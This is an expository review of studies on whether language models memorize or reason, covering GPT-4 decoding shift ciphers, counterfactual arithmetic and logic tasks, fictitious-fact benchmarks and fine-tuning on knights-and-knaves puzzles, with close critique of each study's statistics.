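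With likely words, GPT-4 reached the correct answer after 65% of its faulty chains at rot-13 (55 of 84) and 46% at rot-4 (34 of 74). Output probability can't explain this difference, because the researchers used the same words at both shifts.

Prabhakar and colleagues infer that GPT-4 may be able to reach a rot-13 answer both from the letters it has written and directly from the coded word, through memorization. If the model uses both when it writes the answer, memorization can correct a mistake in the steps. At rot-4, it may have only the written letters to use.

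The results for unlikely words support this idea more strongly. Familiarity with English could help GPT-4 correct "marinfr" to "mariner", but not "xcbrouv" to "xcbrouw". Yet GPT-4 repaired 19 of 84 faulty chains for unlikely words at rot-13, compared with 1 of 79 at rot-4. In those 19 cases, it most likely got information about the correct letters from the coded word itself. GPT-4 can also decode rot-13 sentences without any steps, which is independent evidence that it could decode directly from the coded word.

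Memorization may also help with the steps themselves. Under the noisy-reasoning formula, 26% correct chains at rot-4 implies an error rate of about 4.7% per alphabet step. At that rate, only about 1% of rot-13 chains would be correct, but the table shows 16%. So whatever makes rot-13 easier seems to help with each written letter, not just as a back-up at the end, though the symmetry of rot-13 could again partly explain this.

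### A mismatch in the published results

The table conflicts with another part of the paper. Prabhakar and colleagues write that GPT-4's overall accuracy is generally lower than its "faithful accuracy", the score it would get if its written letters were joined together. They illustrate this with a figure covering all 25 shifts, and say the drop is larger for unlikely words. In the table, only unlikely words at rot-4 fit that description, with accuracy falling from 21% for the steps to 8% for the final answers. In the other three rows, the final answers are more accurate than the steps, and the largest gap is 54 points, for likely words at rot-13.

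A conference poster by Prabhakar and colleagues doesn't resolve the conflict. It describes individual steps as "usually correct", which fits the table, because a model that gets 80% of letters right would write all seven correctly only 21% of the time. But the figure's legend refers to the accuracy of the joined letters. Assuming that the table's rows and columns had been swapped wouldn't help either, because the paper's abstract reports that output probability moved accuracy from 26% to 70%, and these are the table's totals for final answers at rot-13. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the exceptions here would be large.

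A scoring error is one possible cause. If a program scored some correct chains as faulty, repairs would look more common than they were. The results for unlikely words at rot-4 make a general error of this kind less likely, because 7 of the 8 correct answers there followed chains scored as correct. To explain the many repairs at rot-13, an error would have to affect that shift in particular. The contrast between the two shifts is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute number of repairs.

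### Silent repairs in other tasks

In mathematics, models also make errors in one written step and fix them later without comment. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding such cases only on questions that had probably been in the models' training data. This resembles the repairs at rot-13, where a stored answer could make up for a faulty step. However, every question set in the search included some questions that were public before most of the models' training data ended, so the comparison with new questions is limited.

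In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in correct solutions to arithmetic word problems and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 continue from there. Sometimes the models pointed out the mistake before correcting it, and sometimes they reached the right answer without mentioning it. GPT-4 pointed out and corrected the mistake much more often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text. This had less effect on how often it corrected the mistake without mentioning it.

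Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of correction have distinct mechanisms. Their results suggest this but don't establish it, because the more errors a model corrects openly, the fewer remain for it to correct silently. The effects also differed between models, with larger errors making silent corrections rarer in GPT-4 but more common in the other two.

Their method would still improve the cipher experiment. The mistakes in that experiment were GPT-4's own, so the faulty chains at rot-13 may have contained fewer wrong letters than those at rot-4, which would make them easier to repair. Inserting the same wrong letter into otherwise correct chains at both shifts would remove that difference.

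### Hiding the steps and corrupting the example

Written steps might help because the model can use the letters it has written, or merely because writing gives it more computation before it answers. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one version of the prompt, they gave an example that contained only asterisks. In another, they showed the example first with its letters and then with asterisks, and told GPT-4 to think of each letter without writing it down.

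In both versions, accuracy dropped to about the level of the standard prompt. Many of GPT-4's answers were likely words connected with codes or computing, such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Instagram". The extra computation evidently did not make up for the missing letters. The researchers note that other work has trained models to reason internally while producing meaningless filler, so the result applies to models without such training.

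*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes another way to test whether the steps contribute to an answer. The experimenters stopped a model after each written step and asked for its answer immediately. Accuracy was 1.5% from the question alone, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the full chain, so the model built up its answer as it wrote. But when given a finished chain, it tended to read off the stated answer instead of following the steps again.

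Whether the steps in the example were correct mattered much less than whether the model's own steps were. Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the decoded letters in the example with random ones, and in a separate test they described rot-13 but gave an example in rot-14. GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same. They conclude that the example mainly shows the model what format to use. This is reasonable, although rot-13 is the shift for which GPT-4 least needs an example. The same test at rot-10 would better show whether GPT-4 can follow a description alone.

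### A race between counting and remembering in people

Psychologists had proposed a similar pair of paths for people decades earlier. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, suggests that beginners solve a problem with a general procedure and that every attempt leaves a separate memory of the solution. When the problem comes up again, the procedure and all these memories start at once, and the first to finish determines the response. Suppose a person sees a problem for the nth time, and the finishing times are independent of one another. If A(t) is the chance that the procedure is still running at time t, and M(t) is the same chance for one memory, then

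P(no response by time t) = A(t) × M(t)^(n − 1)

The procedure never gets faster, but each repetition adds another memory of the answer that might be retrieved first. In Logan's simulations, the procedure finished first 21% of the time after 16 presentations of a problem and 16% of the time after 32.

One of his experiments used a task very close to a shift cipher. Participants judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. Beginners typically reported counting through the alphabet, and each count adds 400 to 500 milliseconds to the response in this task. Over 12 sessions, each participant saw 80 equations 72 times each. Response times fell along a power curve,

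time = a + b × N^(−c)

where N is the number of presentations and a, b and c are constants. As the theory predicts, the spread of response times fell at about the same rate as the average.

Equations that added 5 fitted less well, because their times began to drop faster after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorized these equations because they were the hardest. Gordon Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered G + 5 = L by his initials.

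The race explains why frequency matters even when a person knows a procedure that always works. It also suggests how GPT-4 could have acquired a letter table for rot-13, since each letter pair would have appeared many times if the training data included many rot-13 messages. Logan's participants had the same limit on transfer, because remembering A + 2 = C doesn't help with A + 3.

But the comparison doesn't hold for the final answer. In Logan's race, only the winner determines the response. GPT-4 has already written its seven letters when it begins the final answer, so speed can't decide the outcome. The repairs look more like the result of combining two sources of evidence. Logan also measured response times in people who practiced one task for hours, whereas the cipher experiment measured the accuracy of a network whose weights no longer changed.

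Psychologists disagree about the race itself. Rickard, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, ran experiments on invented arithmetic in which participants had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. The power curve didn't fit their overall times, but it did fit the times for counting and remembering separately. Rickard argues that this contradicts Logan's theory, and proposes that limits on attention affect how people switch from one strategy to the other. His account is closer to the switch hypothesis, and Logan's is a version of separate routes.

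### How one mechanism could produce the same results

A supporter of the continuum hypothesis could accept every number in the cipher table and still deny that GPT-4 has two paths. When GPT-4 writes its answer, it can use the coded word, the letters it has just written, and learned statistics of English. A single calculation could combine all three, giving the coded word more weight at shifts that were common in training.

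Suppose GPT-4 is decoding a word whose correct answer is "xcbrouw", but it mistakenly writes v as the last letter in its steps. Neither string is more plausible as English. Say the written v favors the wrong answer by 20 to 1. At rot-13, the coded letter might favor w by 50 to 1, so the combined odds favor the correct answer by 2.5 to 1. At rot-4, where the model has had much less training, the coded letter might favor w by only 2 to 1, so the combined odds favor the wrong answer by 10 to 1. The model would then often correct the mistake at rot-13 and almost never at rot-4, even though only the strength of the coded letter's influence differs.

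Cheng and colleagues use a general model with this structure. It adds evidence from the prompt, δ, to a language model's prior, u, on a logarithmic scale:

y = u + δ + noise

Here, y is what the experimenter observes. So far they have tested it only where the evidence favors no answer, as with their random strings of letters. They caution that u summarizes a model's behavior and does not have to correspond to anything stored inside it.

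Studies of network internals give some support to parallel paths. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, examined Llama-2 7B as it solved puzzles about invented creatures, such as "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus." They found that several components wrote the answer at the same time, some taking it from the question and others from the written steps. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes similar findings, with a direct shortcut and a step-by-step process running side by side and converging in the later layers. But the direct path in Dutta and colleagues' experiment can't have retrieved a memorized answer, because the creatures were invented. Their result shows that a model can use two sources at once, but a single mechanism for weighing evidence would also need to do that.

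Measuring repair rates at more shifts would help separate the two accounts. If GPT-4 has a stored table for only a few shifts, it should repair many faulty chains at rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13 and very few at any other shift. If the evidence from the coded word grows steadily with training, the repair rate should rise gradually with the frequency of the shift. Rot-3 and rot-4 would make a particularly good comparison, because they need almost the same amount of counting, people write about them at very different rates, and neither has the symmetry of rot-13.

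## Familiar tasks with changed rules

The cipher experiments changed only one number in a procedure. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to eleven tasks, from addition to chess. Each task has a default version, which follows the rules used in most text, and a counterfactual version, in which the prompt changes a rule. The same skill solves both, so a model that has learned it in a general form should do about equally well on each.

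One pair compares ordinary addition with addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. Carrying works the same way in both, but in base 9 a column overflows at nine instead of ten. In the base-9 sum 47 + 38, the right-hand column adds up to fifteen, which is one nine with six left over, so it gives 6 and carries 1. The left-hand column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is 86, whereas ordinary addition gives 85. Converting to base 10 confirms the base-9 answer: 47 stands for 4 × 9 + 7 = 43, 38 stands for 35, and their sum is 78, or 8 × 9 + 6.

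### Accuracy under the usual and the changed rules

Wu and colleagues tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores when prompted to think step by step. The last column gives its score on a simpler test of whether it understood the changed rule.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, changed | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
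| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 0 | List positions start at 1 | 73% | 25% | 91% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down | 86% | 51% | 99% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Standard rule | Different rule for one attribute | 100% | 61% | 96% |
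| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard board | Knights and bishops trade places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Placing objects in a room | Usual compass directions | Directions rotated by 90° | 98% | 24% | 100% |

Accuracy fell in every row, but in most of them GPT-4 still did far better than guessing. Guessing would almost never produce a correct base-9 sum and would find the right SET card about one time in ten. The exceptions are chess, where guessing gets half the answers right, and the rotated rooms. GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 15% of rooms, averaged over three rotations, compared with about 17% for guessing.

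Accuracy also depended on how common the changed rule was. Without written steps, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. Writing out steps raised its base-9 score to 39% but lowered its base-8 score to 60%. To explain similar drops in other tasks, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that has memorized an answer may make mistakes when it has to write out the derivation.

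Worked examples helped much more. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 97% in base 8. With 16 examples it scored 88% in base 9, and the improvement was leveling off. The gain is as important as the remaining gap, which Wu and colleagues emphasize. GPT-4 could carry out most base-9 additions once it had seen how to lay them out, so its original score of 39% understated its ability.

Other researchers had used a similar method to question whether models can reason by analogy, testing them on letter sequences from a scrambled alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models can generalize to those problems too. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as coexisting on a continuum. They point out that models and problem types that scored high under the usual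 rules also tended to score high under the changed ones. A network with separate routes for memorization and reasoning could produce that correlation too, if better models have a better general procedure.

### What the comprehension checks rule out

A model could fail at base-9 addition by ignoring the instruction and adding in base 10. To test for this, Wu and colleagues asked models which number comes after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20.

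Half of the 200 questions in this check used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, such as 18 in base 9. The other half used numbers ending in 0, whose successors look the same in every base. A model that ignored the change of base would therefore score about 50% on the base-9 check. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM 2 scored 53.5%, so their near-total failure at base-9 sums may mean only that they kept using base 10.

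GPT-4's 90% is much harder to explain this way. Even if all its errors were on numbers that required a carry, it would still have got 80% of those right. If it had understood base 9 in 80% of the addition prompts and then added as accurately as in base 10, it would have scored about 78%, twice its actual score.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a model can use the rule in a longer calculation, and some checks overlap with the task. The programming check, for example, also requires the model to work out the output of code, though very simple code.

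### Whether an unusual rule is harder in itself

Wu and colleagues tried to keep each pair equally difficult, but they acknowledge that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. They also kept only sums whose answers differ from those in base 10, so every base-9 problem involved a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. The extra carries can't explain much of the gap, though, because GPT-4 solved nearly all the base-10 problems, including those with carries.

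Comparing unusual bases gives better evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Base 8 produces longer sums than base 9, and base 16 has more unfamiliar digits than base 11. GPT-4 still did better in bases 8 and 16, the more common base in each pair, with and without written steps.

A harder problem is that changing the base also makes stored facts less useful. A person or model that knows seven plus eight is 15 in base 10 needs an extra step to convert this to 16 in base 9. Similarly, in a task about melodies, a model might recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on this extra step may itself be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the default version too specifically. But a model that completes the extra step correctly is still applying a procedure that works on new cases, so part of the gap may come from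 missing facts rather than a missing procedure.

They also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% on two-digit sums to 83% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 39% to 15% in base 9. They interpret the slower decline in base 10 as an effect of memorization, but noisy reasoning would also produce it. A model that gets each column right 62% of the time will solve about 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums. If it gets each column right 99% of the time, it will solve about 98% and 96%. There are also 81 million possible four-digit sums in base 10, far too many for GPT-4 to have plausibly learned each answer separately.

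Some rule changes may be too easy. If the premises state that all corgis are reptiles, a model can swap "reptiles" for "mammals", solve the familiar problem and swap the words back. Wu and colleagues think this may explain the high scores on that task.

Changing the rules of harder problems can leave some without a clear answer. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two small models with reasoning training performed far worse when competition mathematics problems included an explicitly false rule. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% of them solvable. Unsolvable problems therefore can't explain most of a large drop, but a solvable problem can still be harder than the original.

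### Keeping the task and replacing the facts

Another way to limit differences in difficulty is to keep the rules and change the facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) starts with 100 short documents on well-known subjects, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles. The researchers made ten fictitious versions of each by replacing the real names, numbers and dates. One question is how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, in 1938, and the formation of its governing council, in 1949. Answering it requires ordinary subtraction, but no model can have learned these invented dates in training.

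The replacements followed rules that kept each document consistent. For example, if the original reported 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new figures also had to add up. Dates stayed in the same order, and numbers stayed fairly close to the originals. The researchers searched the web to make sure the invented names didn't belong to anything real. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the material, and 15 people reviewed it and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

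Each document has 12 questions. Some only require finding a stated fact, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another kind of inference. Each of these four types has one question whose answer changes with the facts, one whose answer stays the same, and one whose answer is missing from the document, which the model should decline to answer.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight models with downloadable weights: two each from the GPT-OSS, OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5 families, plus Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1. All nine were 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points less accurate on the fictitious documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate on both sets, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7% on the fictitious one.

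On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and the drop was statistically significant for every model. The paper's headline figure of 15.7 points comes from a single type of question in one small model. Accuracy also fell on questions that only required finding a changed fact in the text, by an average of 5.5 points across the nine models, compared with 7.2 for the reasoning questions. Much of the drop on reasoning questions may therefore come from reading and copying unfamiliar material rather than from reasoning about it.

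Tighidet and colleagues also tested what they call the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis, that models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. If this were the main cause of the errors, a model that failed on a fictitious document would often give the answer that was correct for the real one. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of failed reasoning answers, depending on the model.

An invented name may give a model nothing to trigger its memory, so the researchers ran a second test that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. For the four models tested this way, the rate was still between 2.0% and 3.2%. The researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors, and the second test makes this convincing.

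Memory could still help in a less visible way. In the real documents, memorized facts agree with the text, so a model that uses both may avoid mistakes it would make from the text alone. This would resemble how GPT-4 repaired faulty rot-13 steps. But fictitious names should then also reduce accuracy on questions whose answers stay the same, and only three of the nine models showed a significant drop on such reasoning questions.

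The study found no clear link between the drop in accuracy and how often names appear in training text. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is public, the correlation between the average frequency of a document's names and the drop in accuracy was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. The results therefore show an advantage for real facts over invented ones, but not that this advantage grows steadily with frequency.

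Written reasoning raised accuracy without closing the gap between real and fictitious facts. On reasoning questions, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes a chain of thought, beat the version that doesn't by 15.0 points with real facts and 12.6 with fictitious ones. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting didn't reduce its gap, which was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and 4.4 at the highest.

### Correct answers with no written reasoning

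Reasoning models sometimes reach the right answer before they write any steps. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. When they made the largest of the three answer immediately, it was right on the first attempt about 20% of the time in several widely used languages.

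The model might have calculated these answers internally, or it might have remembered them from training. To investigate, the researchers selected the problems that each model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem so that the old answer should no longer be correct. Separately, they reworded the original problem without changing its answer. The possible results have different implications:

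| After a number changes | After rewording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New correct answer | Correct | The model calculates the answer |
| Old answer | Correct | It recognizes the problem despite the new wording and recalls the answer |
| Old answer | Wrong | It recalls an answer tied to particular wording |
| New correct answer | Wrong | It can calculate but needs familiar wording to set up the problem |
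| Another wrong answer | Correct | Unclear: its calculation may be unreliable, or the new number may disrupt its recall |

Without written reasoning, the largest model gave the old answer to 32% of the changed problems in English and solved 81% of the reworded ones. When it could write out its reasoning, these figures were 20% and 99%. The smallest model gave old answers more often in Swahili, to 52% of changed problems without written reasoning and 19% with it.

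Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorized some answers but mostly recalculated. The rate of old answers probably overstates memorization, because about 10% of the edits accidentally left the correct answer unchanged. But the researchers measured only how often a model repeated the old answer, so the remaining 68% of changed problems in English could include many errors. The test is therefore better evidence against rigid recall than for successful calculation.

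The rewording results are also ambiguous, since a model may recognize a reworded problem by its content and still recall the answer. But the 81% may understate how well the model copes with new wording, because it may have solved some of the selected problems only once in ten attempts, by luck, and might have failed some of them on a second try even if they were unchanged.

On much harder competition problems, the models rarely found the answer early in any of the 11 languages. Whether they were calculating or remembering, they could seldom solve such problems without written steps.

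## Logic puzzles that models memorize and learn to solve

If a model gives the old answer to a problem after a number in it has been changed, it has probably seen the original, but researchers outside the company that trained it usually can't check. Xie and colleagues got around this by generating their own logic puzzles and fine-tuning models on some of them. They could then compare a model's results on the puzzles it was fine-tuned on with its results on slightly altered copies and on new puzzles from the same generator.

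The puzzles are knights and knaves puzzles, which the logician Raymond Smullyan popularized in the 1970s. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what each character says.

### A puzzle and its altered copy

In one of the paper's examples, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight," claiming that the two are the same type.

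If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two are of different types and Oliver is still a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, which makes Jacob a knave.

Now suppose Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight." The argument about Jacob's statement still holds, so Oliver is still a knight. His statement must then be true, so this time Jacob is a knight too.

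For a puzzle with N people, let Bᵢ be true if person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be that person's statement. A solution has to satisfy

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

where ⇔ means "is true exactly when" and ∧ means "and". There are 2^N ways to assign the roles, and an answer counts as correct only if every role is right. A random guess therefore succeeds one time in 4 with two people and one time in 256 with eight.

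### The generator and its six perturbations

The generator gives each person a random statement. The simplest statements claim that somebody is lying or telling the truth, and longer ones combine such claims using "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". A solver program then tries every assignment of roles and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one works. Another program writes a step-by-step solution, assuming a role for one person at a time and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. Finally, the generator turns the puzzle into English with random names. Xie and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles and that roughly 30% have a unique solution, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

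The same software produces six kinds of perturbation:

| Perturbation | Example | Who tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| New statement | Oliver now says, "If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight" | Changes |
| One changed claim | In Oliver's statement, "Jacob is a knave" becomes "Jacob is a knight" | Changes |
| Uncommon names | Oliver and Jacob become Elowen and Osiris | Stays the same |
| New role names | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Stays the same |
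| New order | Jacob's statement comes before Oliver's | Stays the same |
| Flipped roles | Knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth | Stays the same, but with opposite labels |

An illustration in Xie and colleagues' December 2025 version shows why the solver's check is necessary. In its altered puzzle, Jacob says that Oliver is a knave if and only if Jacob is a knight. Oliver must then be a knave, but Jacob could be a knight or a knave, so the puzzle has two solutions and the solver would have rejected it.

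### What the memorization score measures

The consistency ratio is the share of a model's solved puzzles that it also solves after a perturbation. The memorization score combines this with accuracy:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 40 of those 90 after one statement changes. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its consistency ratio is 40/90, or about 0.44, so its LiMem is 0.90 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.50. This is the share of the 100 puzzles that it solved at first but failed after the change.

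A model can fail altered versions of puzzles it had solved without having memorized anything. A solver with no memory and a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, independently of the others, would on average solve 70 of 100 original puzzles and 49 of those 70 after a perturbation. The 21 it lost would give it a score of 0.21. If such a solver has accuracy a, its expected score is a(1 − a), which peaks at 0.25 when a is 50%. The score also leaves out puzzles that a model fails at first but solves after a perturbation. This solver would gain 21 of its 30 failed puzzles that way, so its overall accuracy would stay at 70%.

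This problem affects the 2025 version's scores for models without fine-tuning. The puzzles were newly generated, so the models can't have memorized them. Phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, solved 44% of the two-person puzzles and scored 0.27 after a statement changed, close to the 0.25 expected from random slips. Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, solved 28% and also scored 0.27, so it lost nearly every puzzle it had solved. A model that answered "both are knights" every time would show the same pattern, because changing a statement always changes the answer. These scores are therefore poor evidence for Xie and colleagues' suggestion that models without fine-tuning memorize to some extent.

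The LiMem score on unseen puzzles provides a baseline for the score on training puzzles. If a model has stored every training answer and solves 70% of any other puzzles, it will score 0.30 on training puzzles and 0.21 on new ones. Slips can explain the 0.21 but not the extra 0.09 on training puzzles. That difference still understates the role of memory, because the stored answers raise accuracy on the training puzzles by 30 percentage points. LiMem is therefore best read alongside the accuracy on both sets.

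### Near-perfect recall after fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, training a separate copy of each model for each puzzle size. They used 1,000 puzzles for each size from three to eight people, but only 200 for two people because fewer distinct two-person puzzles exist. One version of the training data gave each puzzle with its answer, and the other also included generated reasoning steps. Llama3-8B usually went through its puzzles 50 times and GPT-4o-mini five times.

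GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its three-person and five-person training puzzles. On eight-person training puzzles, the fine-tuned models had memorization scores (LiMem) of about 0.50 under several perturbations. After training on 1,000 eight-person puzzles, neither model solved more than 31% of new ones. LiMem can't exceed accuracy, so their scores on new puzzles were at most 0.31. Much of the 0.50 on training puzzles must therefore come from having trained on those particular puzzles.

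Memorization scores were higher on larger puzzles, which Xie and colleagues compare to people memorizing what they don't fully understand. But the score would rise with difficulty even if a model had memorized puzzles of every size equally well. A model that has stored all its training answers scores 1 − a, where a is its accuracy on perturbed puzzles, so it scores 0.30 if it solves 70% of them and 0.74 if it solves 26%. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) reports a similar trend with a different measure, applied to individual tokens of a chain of thought. That measure averaged 0.46 for applied mathematics and 0.38 for a simple capitalization task.

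Changing names and reordering statements hurt the models' performance less than changing the logic, so the models had not simply matched each answer to an exact wording. However, a model could still recognize the puzzle and adapt the stored answer, as with the reworded mathematics problems.

Flipping the roles lowered accuracy the most, to almost zero, and gave Llama3-8B a memorization score of about 0.80. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition. Fine-tuning may have made this worse, because every training puzzle began with the same definition and the models could learn to skip it. In either case, a model could reason perfectly under the usual rule and still fail every flipped puzzle. The 0.80 is therefore better evidence that the model relies on the usual rule than that it stored answers, much like GPT-4's trouble with addition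 in base 9.

Training with written steps did not reliably reduce memorization. GPT-4o-mini's scores were not consistently higher when it had learned from answers alone.

### Solving puzzles of other sizes

The same fine-tuning also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on new puzzles after it had trained only on answers, using figures from the version that Xie and colleagues published in 2025:

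| Training puzzles | Two people | Three people | Five people | Eight people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 42% | 17% | 1% |
| 1,000 with three people | 95% | 77% | 46% | 16% |
| 1,000 with five people | 88% | 77% | 57% | 27% |
| 1,000 with eight people | 80% | 71% | 48% | 26% |
| 10,000 with eight people | 88% | 92% | 86% | 52% |

Training on five-person puzzles helped with new eight-person puzzles as much as training on eight-person puzzles did. Stored answers can't explain this, since an answer to a five-person puzzle gives roles for only five people. After training on 10,000 answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles. Guessing can't explain that result, and a model that had only memorized the training answers would have had none to retrieve for new puzzles.

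Reasoning and memorization also increased together during training. As Llama3-8B trained longer on its puzzles, it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were perturbed, yet its memorization score rose. This can happen because the score is the model's accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, a model that solves 30% of puzzles and fails 90% of those after perturbation scores 0.27, while one that solves 80% and fails 70% of those scores 0.56.

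Models trained on eight-person puzzles could fail on two-person ones. When GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with written steps, it solved 84% of new eight-person puzzles and 98% of five-person ones, but only 12% of two-person ones, where it sometimes kept repeating that it had found no contradiction. Llama3-8B, trained on 10,000 eight-person answers without steps, solved 75% of two-person puzzles after two passes through the data and none after 20. The smallest puzzles would be the easiest for anyone who had learned the general method, so the models' procedures were partly fitted to the size of the training puzzles.

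On their project page, *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, Xie and colleagues ask whether the models learned only shortcuts that solve some of the puzzles. One of their examples shows what a shortcut might look like. Isabella, one of five people in the puzzle, says that Alexander is a knight if and only if he is a knave. This is false whatever Alexander is, so Isabella is a knave. Alexander and David both claim that she is a knight (David as part of a longer statement), so they are knaves too. Aurora calls David a knight, so she is also a knave, and Zoey's statement is then false as well. The generated solution takes 13 steps and has to backtrack, but this route solves the puzzle without backtracking. A model that had learned to look for self-contradictory statements could solve many new puzzles this way and fail on those that require a search. It would still be reasoning, in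 the sense of using a procedure that works on new cases, but over a narrower range than one might infer from the accuracy figures.

The published version adds a second family, zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and what each resident owns. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 5,000 of them, also improved on new puzzles but did worse on slightly altered training puzzles than on the originals. The pattern therefore isn't specific to puzzles about liars and truth-tellers.

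### Probing activations for true and false statements

Xie and colleagues used probes to see what the answers-only training had changed inside Llama3-8B. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact, although the network may not use it.

The researchers took test puzzles and added a conclusion to each, such as "Oliver is a knight." They fed 200 correct and 200 incorrect versions to the model and trained a separate probe on each layer's output. Averaged over the seven fine-tuned copies, probe accuracy was about 57% to 65% at the first layer, depending on puzzle size, and peaked at 95% to 97% around the 14th of 32 layers. Accuracy passed 85% at a later layer for larger puzzles. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was usually below 90%.

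Xie and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models learned internally to tell true statements from false ones. The difference between the fine-tuned and original models supports this interpretation, but the peak figures are probably too high. Each probe was scored on the same 400 statements it was trained on, and with 4,096 activation values as inputs at each layer, a probe can pick up chance patterns.

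The models' answers are another reason to be cautious about the probe results. A model that judged each role correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, and answered accordingly would solve about 66% of eight-person puzzles (0.95⁸). After training on 1,000 of these puzzles, Llama3-8B solved 14% of new ones. Either the probes' accuracy overstates how much information the activations contain, or the model doesn't use much of that information when it writes its answer. Testing the probes on statements from other puzzles would help show which.

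### Training on wrong answers

If a model only copies the answers it was trained on, wrong answers should make it worse. Xie and colleagues tested this by corrupting every answer in a training set. For each puzzle, they reversed the roles of a random number of people, from one to all of them. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, trained on corrupted five-person puzzles, did not improve and got worse at puzzles with two to four people. It did improve when at most half of the answers were wrong.

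Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B may have learned from the roles that remained correct in each wrong answer. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because in a five-person puzzle the procedure reverses three roles on average, leaving only 40% correct. A model that learned from each role separately would tend to learn the opposite of the truth, which could explain why GPT-4o-mini got worse. If half of the puzzles have entirely correct answers, 70% of the roles are correct, and it is much less surprising that a model can learn from them.

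Some of Llama3-8B's gain may come from learning how to present an answer. The main test of wrong answers included one solved puzzle in the prompt, and the original model scored 0% or 1% at every puzzle size, although it solved 28% of two-person puzzles without the example. Almost any training that got it to give complete answers in the expected format would have raised its score. But it also improved when asked for reasoning steps without an example, where it had started at 24% on two-person puzzles, so format may not explain the whole gain.

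Corrupted reasoning steps did less harm. GPT-4o-mini still improved when the researchers shuffled the steps in every training example or replaced one step with a step from another puzzle. It learned more slowly and less well than it did from correct steps, and shuffling hurt more than replacing a step. The final answers in these examples were correct, so the model could have learned mainly from those answers.

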